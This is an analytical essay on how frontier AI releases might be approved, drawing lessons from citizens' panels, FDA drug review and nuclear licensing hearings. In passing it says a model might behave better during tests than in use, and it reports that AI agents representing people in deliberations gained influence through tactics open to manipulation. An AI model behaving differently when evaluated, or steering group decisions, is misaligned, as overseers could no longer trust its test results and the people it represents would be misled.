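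ClimateXChange's *Delivering on multiple policy agendas through Citizens Juries* describes the Scottish project as having no specific policy customer, meaning that no public authority had commissioned the juries to inform a particular decision. This probably gave the researchers more freedom, but the juries therefore can't show what happens to principles once officials have to apply them.

The three food conferences of 1999 come close to a natural experiment because they took place in the same month. Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck compared them in *Publics at the technology table* (2001) and concluded that the method "travels well", or works in different national cultures. Panels can function well in different countries and still disagree with one another.

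There is better evidence that panels lean in the same direction. *Promethean elites encounter precautionary publics* compares citizens' panels on genetically modified food in France, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland, and reports that the panels were almost always more cautious than the governing elites. This agreement is impressive because the six countries differ so much in farming and politics. But a panel that is more cautious than the government could favour anything from a labelling requirement to a ban, and a company needs to know which to expect.

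The four groups in Mali reached the same verdict, but not independently, because they heard the same witnesses and met in joint sessions. Unanimity is also weak evidence when an answer is already popular. If nine out of ten such groups would reject modified cotton, four independent groups would all reject it 66 percent of the time.

Their reasons differed more than their verdicts. The large producers worried that poorer neighbours could not afford the seed and that contamination would set villagers against each other. The small and medium producers wanted farmers to control agricultural research. The women wanted to preserve local seeds and traditional knowledge. Cheap seed would have met one of the large producers' objections but not the women's. So anyone turning the verdict into a general rule would have had to decide which group's reasons to follow.

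### Whether organisers steer the result

Organisers make many choices before a panel meets, and each can influence its answer. The question they set may matter most. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* (2001) compares two panels held in 1998, a Swiss one on electricity and a French one on genetically modified crops and food. It concludes that how democratic a conference is depends heavily on how its organisers first frame the issue. For example, a sponsor who asks how to regulate a technology may leave the panel little room to ask whether anyone needs it.

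In Cambridge, Sullivan's instructions directed the board to containment, monitoring and the handling of accidents. The board was free to consider other risks, but the instructions gave it little reason to. The geneticist George Church, who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that people had worried almost entirely about accidental release and had ignored deliberate misuse such as bioterrorism.

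The choice of witnesses also matters. In Denmark the citizens could pick only from the planning committee's suggestions. In Mali the organisers had long worked with peasant movements that favour local control of food. Monsanto, a foundation linked to the seed company Syngenta, a French cotton company and the American aid agency did not attend despite repeated invitations, which may have weakened the case for modified cotton. Monsanto did recommend a South African farmer who grew it, and he testified. Skilled presentation can sway a panel even if the list of witnesses is fair. In Cambridge, the supporters of the research had the more polished argument, according to Cambridge Day, although the existing data also supported them.

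These worries are reasonable, but the six-country comparison is evidence against the strongest version of them, that governments can get the answers they want by sponsoring panels. The panels were repeatedly more cautious than the governments. This finding is less reassuring about the people who run a panel day to day, since they may want something quite different from the government that pays for it.

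Lay members can also resist confident experts. At the four-day Danish conference on environmental economics in 2003, Blok watched economists defend the use of their methods in policy while other experts attacked their assumptions. The economists did not convince the panel. Blok calls such events "expert dissent conferences" because they reveal disagreements that specialists usually keep among themselves. The citizens could use those disagreements only because dissenting experts had been invited, so a panel's protection against steering still depends on who chooses the experts.

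Organisers can make steering easier to detect. The Malian jury had an independent oversight panel, chaired by a former government minister, which approved the selection of jurors and met the organisers every day. Its members judged the hearings balanced. The organisers also filmed the whole event so that others could check. No records exist of what members of the Danish panels said among themselves, so outsiders cannot easily learn how they reached consensus or who dominated the discussion.

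### Whether the losers accept the decision

In Cambridge, some opponents of the research praised the board even though it allowed the work to proceed. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who had supported it, was also impressed. In Mali, scientists who worked on modified crops came to doubt both the farmers' judgement and the legitimacy of the process, and an official responsible for biosafety complained that the jury had made misinformation worse. The outcomes may explain part of the difference, since the Cambridge board gave opponents stricter rules and a committee to enforce them, while the Malian jury gave supporters nothing.

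To establish what the wider public thinks, researchers can't rely on anecdotes about prominent people. They need to assign people at random to different procedures and ask the losers how fair the decision was. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues did something close to this with 181 online workers in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026). The topics were minimum wages, the use of race and gender in hiring, and preference for domestic over foreign workers. Some participants first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system. Some could explore a chart of other people's predicted views and hear recordings of those people describing their experiences. The page announcing each decision then gave the majority vote and a short justification.

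All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the chart rated the process as more legitimate, trusted it more and understood others' views better. They did not consistently become more curious about the other side or more willing to engage with it. The study tested two treatments on 181 people, with only about 45 in each of the four groups, so the size of any benefit is uncertain.

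The experiment tested majority decisions, not panel rulings, so it supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people may find it easier to lose if they have heard from the other side. A consensus conference gives its 14 members this experience, but everyone else gets only a report and some press coverage. To find out whether that is enough to help people accept an unwelcome decision, researchers could tell one random group that a citizens' panel made the decision, tell another that a regulator made it, and compare their reactions.

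If a government ignores a panel's results, it can also lose any legitimacy the panel brought. *Promethean elites encounter precautionary publics* examines why governments sponsor panels that have little effect on policy, and argues that a panel is unlikely to legitimise a policy it did not influence.

### Public input on AI

Companies and researchers have begun to ask lay people about AI, mostly about general principles. In the best-known early exercise, in 2023, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) explains that participants could propose principles on an online platform and vote on other people's proposals. About half the values in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's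 own constitution. The public's list placed more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

The researchers then trained a model on the public's list and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's list. It did as well in tests of mathematics and language, and showed less bias across nine social dimensions. People who used both models found them equally helpful and harmless. Unlike a jury, the participants did not question witnesses, and they had no say in whether to release the model. Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, still used the company's own constitution.

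Surveys reach far more people than citizens' panels, but respondents answer without hearing evidence or discussing it. Anthropic (2026) published a late-2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts. Moving release decisions from companies to a government agency might therefore win less public trust than its advocates hope, unless the agency visibly relies on outside experts.

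*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" of randomly chosen citizens that would accept or refuse uses of personal data on behalf of everyone affected, and set conditions. One of its two scenarios concerns data for training generative AI. An assembly that refused could in principle stop a developer from building a model as planned, which is far more power than an advisory panel has. Nobody has tried this yet, and the assembly would rule on the training data before anyone could know what the finished model can do.

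No citizens' panel appears to have ruled on whether a developer may release a particular AI model, so evidence about how lay people would handle such a case has to come from other technologies. Most panels on those technologies judged a whole class of products. The Cambridge board is the nearest parallel, because it was responding to a planned laboratory and its answer determined whether specific work could proceed.

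The Cambridge board spent 100 hours on testimony and deliberation, which would be hard to repeat for every model. At 30 releases a year, the number in the earlier cost example, one panel would have to sit for 3,000 hours a year, well over a full-time job. Several panels could share the work, but nobody knows how often they would agree about the same model. Money is less of an obstacle. Fulay and colleagues put the cost of a citizens' assembly at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is modest compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

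Secrecy is another problem. To judge a model that might help someone make a pathogen, the panel might need to see exactly what help the model gives, and the organisers could hardly present that at a public hearing.

Panels may be better suited to questions that come up with every model. One example is whether hospitals' need for security tools justifies some added risk of cyberattacks. This is partly a question of values, and the answer won't change much from one release to the next. A panel could answer it once, perhaps to help set a capability threshold, and leave specialists to measure each model.

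### AI agents in place of citizens

AI might reduce the demands on people's time. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested AI agents that each represent one person. An agent interviews its person about a policy question, then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate agent redrafts the policy after every round.

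The first trials used simulated people, who agreed too readily. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, they settled on a text in the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore changed the task to dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities, where more money for one means less for the others.

They then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three methods in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to represent them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap between the single system and joining themselves. In the direct comparison of the three methods, it closed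 58 percent (0.33 of 0.57 standard deviations). It closed 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said themselves. Anthis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models predicted people's individual policy choices more accurately than their political orientation. Neither result shows that an agent would reach the same conclusion as its person after hearing the same arguments. Participants who joined the discussion themselves changed their minds, moving an average of 15.4 percent of their budget to different priorities, and a short interview doesn't give an agent enough information to predict which way its person would have moved.

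Agents also create new ways to steer a result. In 5,947 further discussions with simulated people, agents had more influence over the final budget if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those running on Mistral Large had less. A participant could exploit some of these effects by giving an agent the right instructions, and an organiser could exploit others by setting the speaking order or choosing the models. Among the human participants, 80 percent were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

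Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could consider information that companies and governments can't share with the public. This would help with a model whose dangerous abilities are too sensitive to describe at a hearing. But the experiment did not test this idea, and the people represented would have to accept a decision without seeing the evidence for it.

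## Drug approval, one product at a time

Citizens' panels have judged too few products for anyone to measure how often they are wrong. Drug regulators have ruled on hundreds of medicines, and researchers have measured how long those rulings took, how many approved drugs turned out to be dangerous, and how often two groups of experts disagreed about the same drug.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is also the usual model for people who want a government agency to approve frontier models before release. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) cite a proposal for an FDA-like AI regime that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, made at a congressional hearing in 2023, as well as several later proposals for licences. They complain that the debate has mostly relied on vague metaphors, and describe what the FDA does.

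### From molecule to label

Suppose a company has a molecule that seems to lower blood pressure. It tests the molecule on animals, then needs the FDA's permission to try it on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and works in patients. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail.

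The company then files a very long application containing trial results and manufacturing data. The FDA may refer the drug to an advisory committee of outside medical and scientific experts, joined by representatives of patients and industry. The committee examines the evidence, normally in public, and usually votes. The vote doesn't bind the FDA, whose own staff make the decision. If they approve the drug, they also finalize its label, which states what the drug is for and what the trials found.

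The FDA keeps some control after approval. It can ask for more trials, collect reports of side effects, add warnings to the label or take the drug off the market. But companies have much less reason to cooperate once their drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies.

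The FDA decides on one drug at a time, but general rules determine what the company has to prove. These rules took decades to develop. A 1906 law let federal officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Other rules define what counts as proof. In some fields, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for what patients care about. For example, a cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see who survives.

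These shared rules make verdicts easier to predict. A company knows years ahead roughly which trials it must run, and two reviewers of the same dossier at least ask the same questions. An AI agency could issue verdicts from its first day, but each team of examiners would have to invent its own rules of evidence until the agency had comparable shared ones.

### Review times and the cost of waiting

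The FDA used to review new drugs very slowly. In 1992 it gained the power to charge drug companies substantial fees and in exchange agreed to deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90 percent of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Because the fees and deadlines began at the same time, it is hard to tell which did more to speed up reviews.

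Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical good drug would save 1,200 lives a year. Extending its review by 14 months then causes 1,400 deaths. Suppose also that one application in ten is for a bad drug that would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed, and that the longer review catches all of these while the shorter one catches half. Per application, the longer review prevents 250 deaths on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 5,000) and causes 1,260 (0.9 × 1,400), so the shorter review is far better. But few drugs save 1,200 lives a year. If the typical good drug saves 100, the delay causes only 105 deaths per application, and the longer review is better.

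Officials may give more weight to deaths caused by a bad drug than to deaths caused by delaying a good one. People harmed by a bad drug can often be identified, and they or their families can testify before Congress, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year earlier. This gives the FDA a reason to be more cautious than it would be if it counted all deaths equally.

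Speed also depends on staff, since an agency can't meet a statutory deadline for verdicts without enough people. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency had more than 1,000 openings in November 2026 because it was still recovering from a mass departure the year before.

### Whether deadlines let dangerous drugs through

Reviewers who hurry to meet a deadline may miss safety problems. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in 2008 by comparing drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later received a "black box" warning, which is reserved for severe risks, or left the market. In the first version of their paper, they reported such problems in 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of the others.

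The FDA could not reproduce these figures. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but argued that the FDA's records had missed others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected numbers for approvals from 1993 to 2005. Serious problems affected 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines and 5 percent of the 226 others.

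The threefold difference comes from about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Removing four drugs from the first group's count would cut its rate to about 10 percent. The two sides also seem to have defined "near the deadline" differently. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28 percent of drugs fall into that group.

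Reviewers also probably take longest over the drugs that worry them, so risky drugs would bunch up before a deadline even if nobody hurried, and better counting can't fix this problem. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues. After correcting what they called clear errors in the data and adding plausible confounding variables, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. They were not a neutral party, since Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the original study.

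The idea that deadlines cause mistakes is plausible but unproven. Even if the corrected figures reflect a real effect, they imply about nine extra drugs with serious problems over 13 years, and some of those stayed on sale with a stronger warning. The benefit of faster access to the other 300 or so drugs could well outweigh that harm.

### Whether the experts agree

The FDA's advisory committees offer a rough test of consistency, because a committee and the agency's staff judge the same drug on much the same evidence. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined all 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015, covering devices as well as drugs. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22 percent of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter.

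*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. It found that the FDA followed the committee's vote 88 percent of the time, and was usually more lenient than the committee when it didn't. The apparent conflict with the earlier findings is mostly about how long to wait before counting the FDA's decisions, as the paper's figures for new drugs show.

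| Committee's vote | FDA approved within a year | FDA approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had rejected or was still considering 22 drugs the committee had voted for, and had approved only eight it had voted against. Given more time, it approved most of the first group and a third of all the drugs with a negative vote. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Many companies probably used those two years to gather better evidence, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean the FDA overruled its advisers.

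Cohen's kappa, the statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0.69 on the one-year figures. This is good agreement, but it overstates how well the FDA and the committee would agree if they judged independently, because the FDA knows how the committee voted before it decides. Daval and colleagues also mention that the FDA may organise meetings to favour the answer it wants.

The FDA now asks its advisory committees for advice much less often. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The share of approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021, according to RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval*. The FDA therefore now approves most drugs without an open meeting where outsiders can hear the evidence debated, which weakens one of the approval process's better claims to legitimacy.

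A comparison with Europe comes closer to an independent test. *A comparison of EMA and FDA decisions for new drug marketing applications* (Kashoki et al., 2019), by officials at the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), covers 107 applications that both agencies decided between 2014 and 2016. Their first decisions agreed in 91 percent of cases. Nine differed, and in eight of those the FDA was the one that refused (Brennan, 2019, *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*). After companies resubmitted or appealed, agreement rose to 98 percent, and the agencies still disagreed about only two drugs.

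A high rate of agreement is less impressive when most applications succeed, because two agencies that each approved 95 percent of drugs at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time. According to the EMA, actual disagreements arose most often because the agencies drew different conclusions about whether a drug worked, and next most often because companies had given them different data. Companies often applied to the EMA later, when they had more mature trial results.

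Regulators can reach opposite verdicts on the same trial. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because patients taking it made fewer hospital visits for pain crises than those on placebo. The EMA's committee reviewed the main study in 2019 and decided that it had not shown this. Agencies that both approve a drug may also disagree about why. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined 28 cancer drugs that Europe approved after the FDA had given them expedited approval. It reports that in 19 of these cases, the EMA relied on the same main trials but differed from the FDA on at least one part of the analysis.

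Two large drug regulators on different continents usually reach the same decision. They have had decades to agree on methods, and joint working groups to help them. New AI agencies would have neither at first, so their early decisions would probably vary more.

### Fees, favours and fast lanes

Fees from drug companies paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008. The fees also give the industry leverage. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* points out that the FDA has to submit its budget regularly to the companies that pay them. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks this significantly weakens the agency.

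Companies depend on the FDA too. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company earns most of its profit from its newest products, so it will need the FDA's approval repeatedly and has good reason to maintain a good relationship with the agency. A frontier AI developer would depend on its regulator in a similar way, perhaps even more, because its models go out of date faster than drugs do.

Reviewers who later take jobs in the industry raise the same worry as the fees do. But companies also want to hire people who can get a drug through a demanding review, so reviewers benefit from a reputation for rigour.

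The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, damaged the FDA more visibly. The agency approved it in 2021 although its advisory committee had voted almost unanimously against it. Overruling a committee is weak evidence of capture by itself. RAPS counts ten new drugs that the FDA approved after a negative vote between 2011 and 2021, about one a year. Zhang and colleagues found no association between the FDA's departures from committee advice and either conflicts of interest on the committee or media coverage. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the FDA would have refused the same application from a less influential company.

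The FDA's national priority vouchers come closer to providing such evidence. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, launched the programme in June 2025. A company with a voucher for a product could expect a ruling in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. A preliminary stage came first, which took about 60 days according to the FDA's *FAQs*. To qualify, a product had to serve at least one of five national priorities: responding to a public health crisis, providing innovative therapies, meeting large unmet medical needs, increasing domestic manufacturing and improving affordability.

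These criteria are so broad that the FDA chose among the applicants case by case. When it announced its second batch of vouchers, the FDA said they went to companies that had agreed to do something in return, such as making products more affordable or manufacturing them in the United States. Ten of the 22 voucher drugs belong to companies that made pricing deals with the White House, according to the consumer group CSPI (2026). In April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later it announced three of these awards.

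The ten drugs don't prove favouritism, because affordability was one of the published criteria and a company that had cut its prices met it. But that criterion also makes the programme troubling, because a company could earn a faster scientific review of one drug by pleasing the government about something else. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* reports warnings that reviews this short could turn drug regulation into a series of one-off deals. The same risk would apply to the White House's review of AI models in 2026.

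FDA scientists wrote their own recommendations and then discussed them with a council of senior officials, but the scientific centre responsible for the drug kept the final decision, according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. The legal standards for approval stayed the same. Still, pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) relays suggestions that political appointees were doing the reviewing. Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's office for new drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

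McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than normal. The approvals include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss. It is too early to know whether the fast reviews missed safety problems. The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme and that career scientists were again deciding how fast to review the nine drugs still waiting, but the health department says the pilot is continuing.

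### Why frontier models are a poor fit

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works for drugs because several conditions happen to hold. The regulator can identify the product and the company, tell when the company is testing, and measure the main risks. A new medicine is also difficult to sell secretly, partly because insurers won't pay for it. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

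A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can alter an AI model by training it further or attaching software that gives it new abilities. The regulator then has to decide when an altered model counts as a new product. These changes also make it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but a regulator may learn little about one version of a model from an accident involving another.

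This problem seems manageable for models that stay on the developer's servers. An agency could approve one fixed version together with its safeguards and require a new application for any substantial change. The problem is much worse for downloadable weights, which anyone can modify without telling the agency.

Approval before sale may also come too late for an AI model. A drug that fails its trials does no harm if it is never sold, but thieves can steal the weights of a model that its developer decided not to release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether an agency would have to approve large training runs as well.

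The harms of AI are also harder to measure than those of drugs. Carpenter and Ezell treat this as one of the two greatest obstacles, along with enforcing the testing requirements and the restrictions on development and release. Drug reviewers mostly know what can go wrong. For instance, they look for liver damage because many drugs strain the liver, and they have well-tested ways to detect it. They also have large samples. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, reviewers can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

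Nothing comparable exists for an AI catastrophe. An examiner can run a model through 3,000 test conversations, but can't release it into 3,000 societies and count how many suffer a major cyberattack. Nobody can assign a probability to some dangers, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem to that of financial regulators, whose stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model might also behave better during tests than in use.

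AI risks can also spread across borders. A dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it, so a country can protect most of its residents by refusing to approve it. But a model that helps criminals attack hospitals can harm patients who have never used it, even in countries that banned it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that international agreement on standards matters far more for AI than for medicine.

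### What could make approval work

Carpenter and Ezell think approval is still possible despite these obstacles, and describe several developments that would help. If training stays so expensive that only a few companies can build frontier models, an agency could watch all of them. Training also takes enormous computing power, so the firms that supply it could report large runs that a developer had not disclosed. Developers could set up compliance departments like those at banks and drug companies, and researchers could agree on standard tests.

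The first of these conditions largely holds, since only a handful of developers build frontier models, although cheaper training methods could change that. The oversight condition is much further from being met. Carpenter and Ezell mention that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face far less scrutiny than banks do.

They suggest that governments start with lighter rules and learn from them, such as requirements to register models and report incidents, much as American drug law began with powers to remove products already on sale. Looser regulation abroad does not necessarily lower standards. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but later moved towards its approach.

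The weakness of this plan is that it is slow. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and some of its main reforms followed crises. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI harms may be hard to recover from. A government that fears a catastrophe within a few years can't wait for decades of incident reports. It might reasonably adopt an approval regime it knows is crude, though even *Certified Safe* (2024), which calls on governments to consider approval for frontier models, recommends several preparatory measures first.

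### Approving applications instead of models

The AI Now Institute gathered specialists in drug regulation and AI to discuss the comparison. In its memo, the institute argues that FDA-style approval transfers most directly to applications, meaning products built for a particular use. An examiner can check whether software that reads X-rays finds tumours. People might use the base model underneath for almost anything, so the examiner would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which the institute considers potentially intractable. For base models, it points to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and at a minimum wants developers to document their models and training data.

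*Certified Safe* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, which is evidence that approving applications is feasible. These devices have a stated purpose, so reviewers can ask both whether they are safe and whether they work. The AI Now Institute wants regulators to ask AI companies for the same evidence of benefit, arguing that nobody can weigh benefits against harms if only the harms have been measured.

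But approving applications leaves a large gap. Suppose an agency approves a hospital scheduling assistant built on a model that is also very good at hacking. The assistant may be safe, but criminals could use the same model through another service or download its weights. Dangers that come from what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or why, need some check on the model itself. A government could use both kinds of approval, since one covers a particular use and the other covers the model's capabilities.

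The FDA approves a drug for the particular conditions on its label, and doctors then control who gets it. If the developer keeps the weights private, an AI agency could similarly approve a powerful hacking model only for vetted security firms, and ask for evidence that it helps them.

### The people kept waiting

Delays under an approval regime for AI would harm people, as delays in drug approval do. If a new model is much better at finding security flaws, a hospital that waits ten months for it stays exposed for ten more months. Researchers who could use it to develop medicines lose the same time. The people harmed would be almost impossible to identify, as are the patients who die waiting for a drug.

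The objection is strong if every model gets a slow review. At 30 releases a year, the figure in the earlier cost example, ten-month reviews would leave about 25 models waiting at any moment, and developers would probably have replaced many of them before the agency ruled. Two-month reviews would leave five. However, waiting often does less harm than it does for a drug, because customers can usually keep using last year's model, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease has no alternative.

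The benefit of waiting also varies more. Most new models are probably only slightly more dangerous than those already in use, so studying them for ten months would prevent little harm. A few may be able to cause serious harm in ways no earlier model could. An AI agency should therefore spend most of its time on those few, and it would need a published test for identifying them. If officials decided case by case which models could skip the queue, developers would have the same reason to seek their favour that drug companies had under the voucher programme.

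## Siting hearings and local votes

A drug company deals mainly with the regulator, and patients have little formal part in the decision to approve a drug. People who object to a power station often have more influence, because the law lets them challenge it in a siting hearing, a formal proceeding on whether one facility may be built in one place. An ordinary public hearing gives the public much less influence because, as Participedia defines it, citizens may comment but officials don't have to act on the comments or even reply.

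Nuclear licensing in the United States shows how a siting hearing works. A utility that wants to build a reactor applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If the application is complete enough to review, NRC staff begin examining it and publish a notice. Anyone whose interests the licence may affect, such as a person living near the site, has standing, the right to ask for a hearing. The objector must also list specific claims, called contentions, such as that the utility has underestimated the risk of flooding.

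A licensing board, usually three people with legal and technical expertise, rejects contentions that are vague or irrelevant. If it accepts any, the two sides disclose documents and submit evidence. In a formal hearing, lawyers cross-examine the witnesses. But most nuclear hearings now rely mainly on written testimony, and the board asks most of the questions. The board then rules on the contentions. The losing side can appeal to the five commissioners who head the agency, and then to a federal court.

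### Moving common questions into general rules

The NRC licensed the Limerick nuclear plant, about 35 miles from Philadelphia, in 1984 after 95 days of hearings that produced a 20,000-page transcript, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). Many of the questions at such hearings are the same for every plant, so the NRC has settled some of them with general rules.

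One way is design certification. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines a standard reactor design once and approves it by rule, and, as with aircraft, that approval covers every copy. A company that wants to build the reactor still has to show that it suits the site, but local opponents generally can't reopen the design. *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, a rule the commission issued in October 2026, also lets companies reuse safety work from demonstration reactors that the energy or defence department has authorised.

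The NRC's predecessor used a rule for nuclear waste too. In 1974 it adopted a table of the environmental costs of making a reactor's fuel and disposing of its waste, and told licensing boards to use those figures without further discussion. For the table, the agency assumed that the most dangerous waste would never escape once buried. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, wanted each board to consider the chance that the waste would escape.

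The courts took nine years to settle this. An appeals court rejected the waste part of the rule in 1976 because the procedure had limited opponents' ability to air the issues, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1976). The Supreme Court overturned that decision, the NRC revised the rule, and the appeals court struck it down again in 1982. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the rule with no dissents.

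The NRC had admitted that water might enter a repository and carry waste out. It called the evidence that a suitable site could be found "tentative but favorable" and argued that cautious figures elsewhere in the table made up for any optimism. It saw no advantage in having every board weigh the same uncertainty again. The Court held that the agency had considered the relevant factors and explained its choice rationally, without finding that the assumption was correct.

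The NRC had a good reason to use a single answer for every plant. A board in Ohio knows no more about a future repository than one in Vermont, and two boards might assign different risks to identical waste. But the single answer could have included the uncertainty. Because the NRC assumed zero leakage, the risk of a leak could never lead a board to reject a plant, even one whose benefits barely exceeded its other drawbacks. The United States has still not opened a permanent repository for spent fuel from commercial reactors, so nobody has been able to test that assumption.

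### What opponents lost

Limerick shows what opponents lost through this change. In 1996 the NRC listed 92 environmental issues that arise when a plant renews its licence, and settled 68 of them for all plants by rule. It also decided that each plant needed only one study of ways to make a severe accident less harmful. Limerick already had one from 1989.

When Limerick's owner applied in 2011 to run the plant for another 20 years, the NRDC argued that the study was out of date. A licensing board agreed to hear the argument, but the commissioners reversed that decision because they saw the argument as an attack on a general rule. The NRDC then asked them to waive the rule for Limerick. They refused because the NRDC's information did not set Limerick apart from other plants with old studies. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2016.

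An objection was therefore less likely to get a hearing if it applied to more plants. The commissioners did tell their staff to review the NRDC's new information, and the NRDC could have petitioned for a change to the rule but chose not to. But a petition gives an opponent less bargaining power than a contested hearing, which can hold up a licence.

An AI agency that used capability tiers could run into the same problem. If a researcher found that the official hacking test missed a class of attacks, the objection would apply to every model's tier, so a hearing on one model might exclude it. The agency would need a quick way to reconsider the test. The NRC promised to review its 1996 rule every ten years, which would be far too slow for models that developers replace within months.

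### Deadlines for nuclear licences

Congress and the White House have recently pushed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide license applications faster. *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, a rule the agency proposed in March 2026, describes both sets of deadlines. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gives the agency 25 months to decide certain applications that use an approved design at or beside an existing nuclear site. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 allows 18 months for any new reactor and a year for the continued operation of an existing one.

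Contested hearings threatened these deadlines because they generally began only after the staff finished their review. Under the final rule, in force since December 3, 2026, they start as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention, and the safety standards stay the same. The NRC aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

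The rule sorts hearings into three tracks. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, gives the targets as 262 days for the most complex cases, 217 for most renewals and 147 to 162 for the simplest. People who want a hearing have 60, 45 or 30 days to request one. The NRC expects hearing requests in 15 proceedings a year and expects about a third of those proceedings to reach an evidentiary hearing. It estimates that contested cases will cost all participants a total of $46.5 million a year, down from $59.9 million.

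That is still about $3.1 million per proceeding. If each hearing cost that much, a general rule in the earlier invented example would break even at about five releases instead of 20.

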